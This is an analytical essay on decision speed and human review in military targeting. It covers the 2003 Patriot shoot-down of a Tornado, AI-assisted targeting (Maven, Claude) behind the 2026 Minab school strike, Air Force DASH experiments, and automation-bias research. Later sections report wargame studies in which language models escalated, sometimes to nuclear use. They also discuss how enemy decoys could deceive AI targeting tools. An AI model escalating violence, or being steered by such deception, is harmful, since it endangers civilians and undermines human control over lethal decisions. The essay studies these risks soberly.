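In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry that followed.

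The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's computer classifies objects on radar by their flight path and other characteristics. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions, and the screen showed it coming directly at the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

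The battery's main job was to protect ground troops, but the rules of engagement also let the crew fire in self-defence without asking anyone, which is a form of advance delegation. U.S. Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

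A human was formally in the loop, because the crew launched the missile. But the crew had little to go on except the computer's classification. Their training focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms, and it taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The next section describes experiments that measure this kind of trust.

The classification criteria were also too broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward its base met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

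### Why nobody recognised the Tornado

Several other safeguards could have identified the aircraft or kept it away from the battery.

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal (Mode 4) | The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had lost power |
| Simpler code that all coalition aircraft used (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Picture of the surrounding airspace from battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
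| Emergency procedure for aircraft that cannot identify themselves | The Tornado's crew did not know that their equipment had failed |
| Planned route home | The planners had not allowed for the positions and range of the Patriot batteries |

These failures were connected, so two breakdowns could defeat four of the five safeguards. Without its own communications equipment, the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which may also explain why it lacked the Mode 1 codes. The fault in the Tornado stopped it from sending its encrypted reply, and because no warning light came on, the crew had no reason to use the emergency procedure.

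The missing codes might have made no difference. The Ministry of Defence found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission, and an aircraft cannot answer in any mode if its equipment has no power. The inquiry still counted the codes as a contributory factor. Ground crew had checked the equipment before the engines started and found it working, but under the procedures of the time they tested only Mode 4.

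A missing reply was weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war. The military had already seen the problem in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30-day campaign. If one in 100 had failed to answer (an invented rate), about 410 friendly flights would have been silent.

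### How many engagements were correct

Patriot did well at its main task. Its batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

Ten days after the Tornado's loss, on 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, according to The Register (2004). Patriot had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The board's full report is classified, and the public summary gives far less detail than the British inquiry gives about the Tornado.

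In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the fighter bombed the battery's radar, Fox News reported. The pilot thought the battery was an enemy missile system.

In the engagements that the board describes, the batteries fired at nine hostile missiles and two friendly aircraft. About 18% of their targets were friendly, although they shot down a coalition aircraft on only one in every 20,500 flights. An error that is very rare per flight can account for a large share of alarms when real attacks are also rare, so a crew that sees a hostile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong.

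Neither figure includes the times when a crew saw a false alarm and held fire. There may have been at least one, since The Register quotes a witness who said a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!"

### What the investigators wanted changed

The Defense Science Board traced part of the problem to Patriot's design. Its largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, in which people might not keep up. In Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among thousands of friendly flights, so the board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to Mode 4 and safe return corridors for aircraft.

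More control would have done little to help the crew that shot down the Tornado, because they had no good way to check the computer's output. The board found that the main air defence systems shared data much less well than people tended to assume, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

The British recommendations dealt mainly with the aircraft and the planning of its route. The head of the RAF's Strike Command wanted every aircraft to exchange an identification signal with a control authority after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of failure. The inquiry also asked for closer coordination between those who planned the use of airspace and those who ran operations in it. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence reported that it was carrying out the recommendations. These are all ways to get better information to the people involved before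 the minute in which a Patriot crew must decide whether to fire.

### From intelligence records to an approved target

In the war on Iran, US commanders could prepare much of their target list before the fighting began. They used the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a program that combines data from many sources, identifies the most important targets and helps choose weapons for them.

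A strike on a fixed site starts with an intelligence record of the site's location and contents. Maven combines these records with other data and helps planners identify and rank possible targets. Officers can then plan the strike in the same program by clicking, dragging and dropping. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says this cuts hours or days of work to minutes. According to Newser, officials say people still approve every target.

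Part of the American version runs on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role, in which Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The two accounts may differ mainly in wording, since moving a site to the top of a strike list suggests it as a target even if an analyst entered it in a database years earlier.

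O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that the United States and Israel, using Maven, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though reviewers could spend longer on each because many people worked in parallel and had prepared some targets beforehand. Still, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing intelligence was exceedingly small and that mistakes would follow.

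Published figures on Maven's accuracy are old and measure only how well it recognises objects. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data reported in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Newer versions may be much better, but recognising a vehicle in a picture is a different task from noticing that the record of a building is out of date.

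Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI helped leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react". By July he had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces and shipping in November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military victory.

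### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other death counts run as high as 175. Parents were on their way to take their children home because the war had just begun.

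In March, journalists reported that a preliminary US inquiry had found American forces responsible. The physical evidence supports this finding. Just Security cites video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the adjacent naval base and missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, which no other country in the war is known to use. By June the United States had not formally admitted harming civilians, though it had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

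The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside its perimeter. The Facultad de Ingeniería del Ejército's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall appeared between them between 2013 and 2016. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the military did not update its record to reflect the change. According to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike said that the building had been identified as a factory and was an approved target.

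Officials had several chances to notice the mistake.

- **An analyst's note.** Years before the war, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site. The note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder.
- **Public information.** The school had a website and a presence on social media that went back years, as a Reuters investigation republished in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found.
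- **Satellite images.** New walls and a separate entrance were visible to anyone who compared recent pictures with older ones. According to Semafor, it is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison.
- **Warnings about old data.** Senior officers received repeated messages that intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and needed checking again. Three sources told CNN that officers bypassed these warnings and that this directly contributed to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

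The warnings matter most for judging the approval step because they were about exactly this kind of error. CNN's sources said officers had set them aside for expediency. Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’* (2026) reports that the officers still added the targets to the strike list shortly before the attack. The account comes from unnamed sources, and the officers have not publicly given their side.

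### How much of the blame belongs to AI

In September Bloomberg reported on the unreleased Pentagon review, citing officials involved in it. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), they named old intelligence, stale satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting among the causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the administration, adds staffing cuts. Its headline overstates the findings it describes, in which AI is one of four causes.

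Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, and Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he had not conducted an investigation.

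These claims can all be true. If a program's records list a school as a military site, the program will recommend the school as a target even when it works as designed, and the person who approves the recommendation may see only the same records. The software then made no technical error, but the planners who relied on it still checked less than they should have.

Militaries have killed civilians by mistake without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. The clearest effect of AI-assisted planning is that the same staff can process more targets. Suppose one record in 500 describes a civilian building as military. A force that strikes 100 targets a day would hit such a building every five days on average, while one that strikes 1,000 would hit two a day, unless it also did ten times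 as much checking.

Larry Lewis, who founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the Center for Naval Analyses, also briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot in 2003 and 2004. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI could make such errors happen faster if it only copied existing military tasks. Lewis considers checking the results afterwards more important than whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

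The public cannot yet check accounts of the Iran school strike. An investigation began in March, but the Pentagon delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them as of 26 November. Nine months is not unusually long for a military inquiry, since the British summary on the Tornado came out after 14 months. But an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, according to another report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

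### Would a longer review have helped?

A slightly longer wait would probably have saved the Tornado. The inquiry found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A crew with a minute to decide can wait for most of that minute and still fire, provided that the interceptor can reach the target in time. The Patriot crew had been trained to engage early, so they gave up some of the little time they had.

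Waiting was also risky, because if the contact had been a real anti-radiation missile, a late shot could have missed, leaving no time for another, and the crew could have been killed. The inquiry considered the criteria too broad for Iraq, which suggests that such an attack was fairly unlikely, but the crew had not been trained to know this. A data link to headquarters would have been better than a longer wait, because someone there might have recognised the Tornado within the same minute.

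At Minab, spending more time on the same record would probably have changed nothing. Semafor points out that reviewers who had been told only that the building belonged to a naval base had little reason to doubt it. Someone could have found the error, but only by looking for new evidence, such as a recent satellite picture.

| | Tornado, 2003 | Minab school, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system or record showed | A missile heading for the battery | A military building |
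| Time available for a check | About a minute | At least the weeks of planning before the war |
| What set the pace | The speed of an apparent attack | Mainly the attackers' own plan |
| What could have exposed the error | A short wait, or a link to headquarters | Recent images, the analyst's note or the school's website |
| Risk of checking for longer | The crew's lives, if the missile was real | A later strike on one building |

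Commanders had reasons to strike quickly on the first day. Leaders can go into hiding and missile launchers can move, and the attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. But a building that had stood in the same place for years had a much longer decision window. Under the formula from the first section, if that window lasts 30 days on average, a two-hour review would reduce the expected value of a correct strike by about 0.3%. Planners could have attacked the recently verified targets first and left the others for later.

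The work would also have been manageable. Assuming two hours per target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 2,000 hours, or one week for 50 analysts. Good image analysts may be scarce, though, especially after staffing cuts. Reviewing all 13,000 targets of the first month to the same standard would have taken about 150 analysts working full time. A force with only 50 has to strike more slowly or check less.

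The law also bears on that choice because it requires attackers to take all feasible precautions to verify a target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to do so. A United Nations mission later cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes. Far more verification is feasible for a staff with weeks than for a crew with one minute.

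AI could do some of this checking. By September Central Command had tightened its targeting procedures and was using AI more widely to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). In November TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described a new focus on civilian protection at Palantir. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools and so do not get them. Software could compare old and new images of every site on a list and flag each new wall or entrance for an analyst. It would have to use fresh images and public information, because a second program reading the same old record would only confirm the first one's mistake.

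## Experiments that time human and machine decisions

The strikes on Iran show how many targets a staff can process with AI, but not how the same staff would have done without it. The US Air Force has been making this kind of comparison since April 2025 in a series of two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In Las Vegas, air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from screens, solve simulated combat problems with and without AI tools that programmers build for the event.

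### The DASH experiments

In the first experiment, battle managers worked out what a crew could do about a given object, from attacking it to resupplying it. Four companies and a military coding team wrote software to list the options. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that the battle managers first ran a combat scenario with their usual tools, then ran similar ones with the new software. Decisions took a seventh as long on average with the software, which made about as many errors as people did. Because the unaided run came first, practice may account for some of the gain in speed.

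In the second experiment, in July 2025, crews had to choose a weapon for each target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software returned options in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many as crews working alone, with similar accuracy. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

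Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind the experiments, gave a more cautious account that September. People wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of the AI's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, and General Claude gave the example of a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

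Both accounts can be true, since a tool can be as accurate as people and still be wrong fairly often. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised that to above 90%.

Writing plans faster saves less time if somebody has to check them. Suppose a crew needs two minutes to check a plan (an invented figure) and 70% of the plans are sound. Checking all ten takes 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three of their own. A crew that stops at the first sound plan needs about three minutes on average. That is about five times as fast as people writing their own plans, although the software wrote its plans 120 times as fast. This assumes the crew can recognise an unsound plan. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle management programmes, wants to keep AI tasks narrow so that operators can tell roughly what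 a correct answer should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*.

The third experiment, in September 2025, required complete courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. Canadian and British operators joined the Americans. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were workable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable.

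| Experiment | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List possible actions | Baseline run | One-seventh of the time, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some unworkable |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write full courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% workable | Under 1 minute, 97% workable for the best tool |

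The best of several tools scored 97%, and the Air Force's release gives no scores for the others. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, described other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The crews and the tools all received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people forgot or misremembered parts of them. The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the text so that its software could use them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

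The organisers could not fully build weather into the simulation, so staff announced its effects, such as an airfield closure. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making the kind of mistake General Claude described.

The Air Force has not said how many battle managers took part, though it has given the number of development teams (five in the first experiment and seven in each of the next two). The 48% is hard to interpret without the number of battle managers. If it meant 12 workable plans out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 66%. The best tool would still be well ahead, but the size of its lead would be uncertain.

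In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for all three tasks in a larger experiment. In Henley (2026), *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, says his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one assignment but completed five or six in that time with the software. This is one officer's estimate after a week of practice, and the project was still analysing its data when Ohlund described the results in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Another DASH followed in July, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. Henley's article of the same title reports that the rules of engagement changed while the crews were working, which makes the test more realistic, but gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

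### Approval, deception and consequences

The published times include writing a plan but not waiting for permission to carry it out. Ohlund said in 2026 that a battle manager has no authority to use a space or cyber weapon and can only prepare options for a general. If the general takes an hour to answer, cutting the planning from 19 minutes to one shortens the whole process from 79 minutes to 61, or by 23%. Approval delay rises from 76% of the total to 98%, so a commander who sees those figures may well decide to cut the general's review next.

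The project's use of "human on the loop" could hide such a change. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund uses the phrase for an arrangement in which the computer makes, ranks and sequences all the recommendations and a person makes some final decisions. If nothing happens until that person approves, the human is still in the loop in the usual sense, but sees only the computer's options, in the computer's order.

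None of the Air Force's accounts describes an opponent who feeds the tools false information. In the third experiment, the best tool had an advantage because it retained the whole briefing, and the briefing was true. An enemy would try to corrupt that information with decoys, imitation signals or aircraft that behave like something else. An experienced officer might notice that the information looks suspiciously convenient, which a tool that follows its data exactly might miss. The experiments so far can't show whether officers or tools would do better against this kind of deception.

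Nobody flew the plans either. Evaluators judged whether each plan was workable, not whether it had the right target. A plan to strike the school in Minab could have passed such a test if the missiles had the range and suited the building.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Other experiments have measured how often people follow a machine that is wrong. The largest one on a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.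 The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct.

People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% among those with the most. Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias because some of the advice was right. Participants also averaged just 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, barely better than chance, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

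Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians after adjusting for other differences. Cadets' practice scores were much higher (77% correct against 52%), but the gap in switching remained after adjustment for those scores.

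Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The reported rate, about 45% of trials in each group, is probably too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and 44% of those rounds included AI advice, which gives about 519 trials with advice in all, and the researchers counted 516. They therefore seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

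The cadets switched almost twice as often when told that the adviser, human or machine, had undergone extensive testing. In the experiment, an adviser described this way was no more likely to be right, although trusting the description is sensible in an army that tests its equipment. A misleading label on a real system could do more damage among trained officers who rely on such labels than among people who ignore them.

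Experienced soldiers also seem wary of machines when civilians are at risk. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a close replica of a military AI targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026), whose author ran what appears to be the same study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, adds that participants approved strikes more readily on a human intelligence officer's advice than on the AI system's.

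Features that explained the AI's reasoning made participants less averse. This is an improvement only if they became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, rather than approving more of both.

Aversion to automation can also cause deaths. Kahn and colleagues point out that the crew of the *Vincennes* rejected a correct identification of the airliner by the ship's Aegis system, the opposite of the Patriot crew's error. Training operators simply to trust machines less, or more, would reduce one kind of accident and increase the other.

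### What a few seconds of review can add

None of these military studies tests an officer who has five seconds to approve a strike. The limit of seven or ten seconds applied to the participant's first judgement, before the advice appeared. That order probably helps, because people can compare the advice with a judgement they have already committed to. An officer who sees the machine's recommendation first has no earlier judgement to compare it with.

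The most direct evidence on haste comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI advice, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Under time pressure, the pathologists gave the AI's suggestions more weight, and the bias appeared to reduce their accuracy more than haste alone would explain. But haste reduced accuracy less with AI help than without it. A hurried person may therefore do better with AI help than alone, but still be poor at catching the AI's mistakes.

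Whether the reviewer adds accuracy depends on three rates. If the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly rejects a share *r* of its correct answers, the accuracy of the pair in a yes-or-no decision is

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

A reviewer who catches half of a machine's errors and rejects 5% of its correct answers would raise accuracy from 70% to 81.5%. If the machine were already right 97% of the time, the same reviewer would lower accuracy to about 93.7%, because there would be few errors to catch and many correct answers to reject.

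The harm from each kind of error also matters in a decision to kill. In 1,000 decisions with the better machine, this reviewer stops 15 wrong strikes and about 48 correct ones, so the review is still worthwhile if a wrong strike does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a missed opportunity. A strike on a school easily meets that condition, but an interceptor fired at an empty drone over a field may not.

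A few seconds can be enough to catch a machine's error if the reviewer has information the machine lacks, such as a live picture of the target, and knows which mistakes to look for. The operator in DASH 2 could have rejected the infrared weapon at once by looking at the sky. A person who sees only a score and a recommendation has little basis for catching an error, so the approval mostly adds delay. Kahn and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore become less alert as the technology improves and the remaining errors become harder to find.

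### From autonomous weapons to language models in wargames

In a crisis between states, a fast and correct response can still do harm if it leads the opponent to escalate. RAND examined this danger in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. People played the governments in a fictional future crisis in East Asia, with autonomous weapons on both sides. The players decided how much freedom to give their machines, and some used those settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The researchers concluded that machines are worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence relies on, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

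The machines in that game were hypothetical. The game shows that people can imagine a plausible way for speed to lead to unintended escalation, but a single game is weak evidence of how often that would happen in a real crisis.

Later researchers let actual language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from a fixed list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without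 the usual safety training, which a sensible government would not use to make decisions.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who played in teams, and to language models that simulated such teams. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts', but could be more aggressive and varied with the model and the task setup. When the models simulated a discussion, the team members agreed too readily. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which is a serious defect in a simulation of human judgement.

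Kenneth Payne of King's College London published the best-known newer study, *AI Arms and Influence*, in February 2026. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In about 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose to give way, though some reduced the level of violence for a time. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

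Payne's most relevant result for decision speed is that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when it knew the game would end at a certain turn. A deadline can therefore change what a model decides as well as how quickly it has to decide. But these deadlines were turns in a game, and the model had as long as it needed to compute each move. The experiment did not measure what happens when a government gets an answer in seconds instead of hours.

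### Why these games are a poor guide to real crises

The sample is small, with 21 games and three models. Repeated runs of the same model with the same instructions show how much its answers vary, but they cannot be counted as separate, independent governments. All three models had successors by late 2026, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

The script also affects the results, because a game that lists nuclear attack beside trade talks makes both equally easy to choose, whereas a real leader would have to persuade advisers, issue orders and live with the consequences. The models have no voters or cities at stake. They may also detect that the situation is a game, as human players do, and both may take risks that they would otherwise avoid.

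Small changes to the instructions can change how much a model escalates. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to the design that Rivera and colleagues had used, and escalation fell substantially. This is encouraging for a staff that wants cautious advice, but a careless or aggressive user could probably push the same model toward escalation, so a tendency measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

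These weaknesses matter to military planners, who are starting to use the models in their own wargames. Military Strategy Magazine describes an experiment at the US Army War College with staff officers from a theatre army, the headquarters for Army forces in a region. In the experiment, language models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering long exchanges. Separate software can supply some of these abilities, and newer models may have improved. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a senior Air Force official's prediction on 30 November that AI will transform wargames in the coming years. If an AI opponent escalates more readily than a real government would, officers who train against it may learn to strike early when waiting would be safer. Organisers could check the AI for this tendency by first running the same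 scenario with human experts, as Lamparth and colleagues did.

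## Whether competition for speed reduces human control

Real opponents, like the aggressive AI ones in wargames, could pressure governments to act early. If a rival's machines attack without waiting for human approval, a force that still requires it may lose before anyone approves a response. Several scholars argue that this fear will lead states to drop the approval step one after another, even if they would prefer to keep it. US policy in 2026 only partly supports this argument. The government was trying to buy and field autonomous weapons faster, but its stated reasons concerned cost, industry and a technical lead more than reaction times in combat.

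### The argument for a race

*When Speed Kills* (2019), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, examines how autonomous weapons could affect arms races and deterrence. It focuses on the possibility that such weapons may act faster and that people may have less control over them. According to *Risky Business* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, Horowitz pointed out that a country that fights at machine speed may win a conflict faster but may also lose faster.

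Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains how this fear could extend to nuclear weapons. A government that expects to lose a conventional war very quickly may think it will have no time for a reasoned decision about its nuclear forces. It might then prepare to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or give lower commanders advance permission to launch. Haste also makes leaders more likely to rely on snap judgement.

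Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that one side's restraint may not last. A remotely controlled weapon has to wait for its operator's command to arrive, so a weapon that needs no command can beat it. They quote Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority only in "things that go faster than human reaction time, like cyber or electronic warfare". Work conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

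Their worst case is a political crisis in which two swarms of armed drones are close together. The software on each side has a split second to react to signs of an attack, or that side may lose its whole swarm. The software could mistake sunlight glinting off metal for a rocket flame and start shooting. Neither side can test beforehand how its software will interact with the enemy's. Two booksellers' pricing programs interacted in a similar way on Amazon in 2011, reacting to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. One of the sellers stepped in before anyone bought the book.

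Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, compares such a runaway exchange to the stock market's "flash crashes". In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre argued that markets can suspend trading when prices move too fast, but battlefields have no equivalent safeguard. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre said that large-scale machine warfare was probably several decades away. People might then direct it the way a coach directs a team from the sidelines, unable to intervene in individual moves.

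Scharre illustrates the value of human judgment with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on watch in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later put the chance that the attack was real at 50%. Petrov had some minutes, a second source of information and a reason to doubt the first, so the case supports giving people time and evidence more than it supports simply requiring their approval.

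### A two-state game

A simple game with invented payoffs shows when the argument holds. Two rival states each decide whether to keep or remove the step at which a person approves an attack. Each cell lists State A's payoff first and State B's second.

| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A removes approval | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by removing the approval step. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps the step, and 2 instead of 1 if B removes it. The same is true for B, so both remove it and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

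*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how language models behave in such games, includes a similar scenario in which a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them. One answer from each model is weak evidence of what a government would do.

The game so far leaves out accidents. Suppose that accidents reduce the expected payoff of a state without the approval step by *c*. Removing the step then yields 4 − *c* against a rival that keeps it and 2 − *c* against a rival that has also removed it. If *c* is 0.5, removal is still the better choice in both cases, and the two states end up with 1.5 each. If *c* is 1.5, a state does better by keeping the step. It gets 3 rather than 2.5 if its rival keeps the step, and 1 rather than 0.5 if its rival removes it. The threshold is 1, the amount a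 state gains from speed. Above it, both states keep the step even without a treaty.

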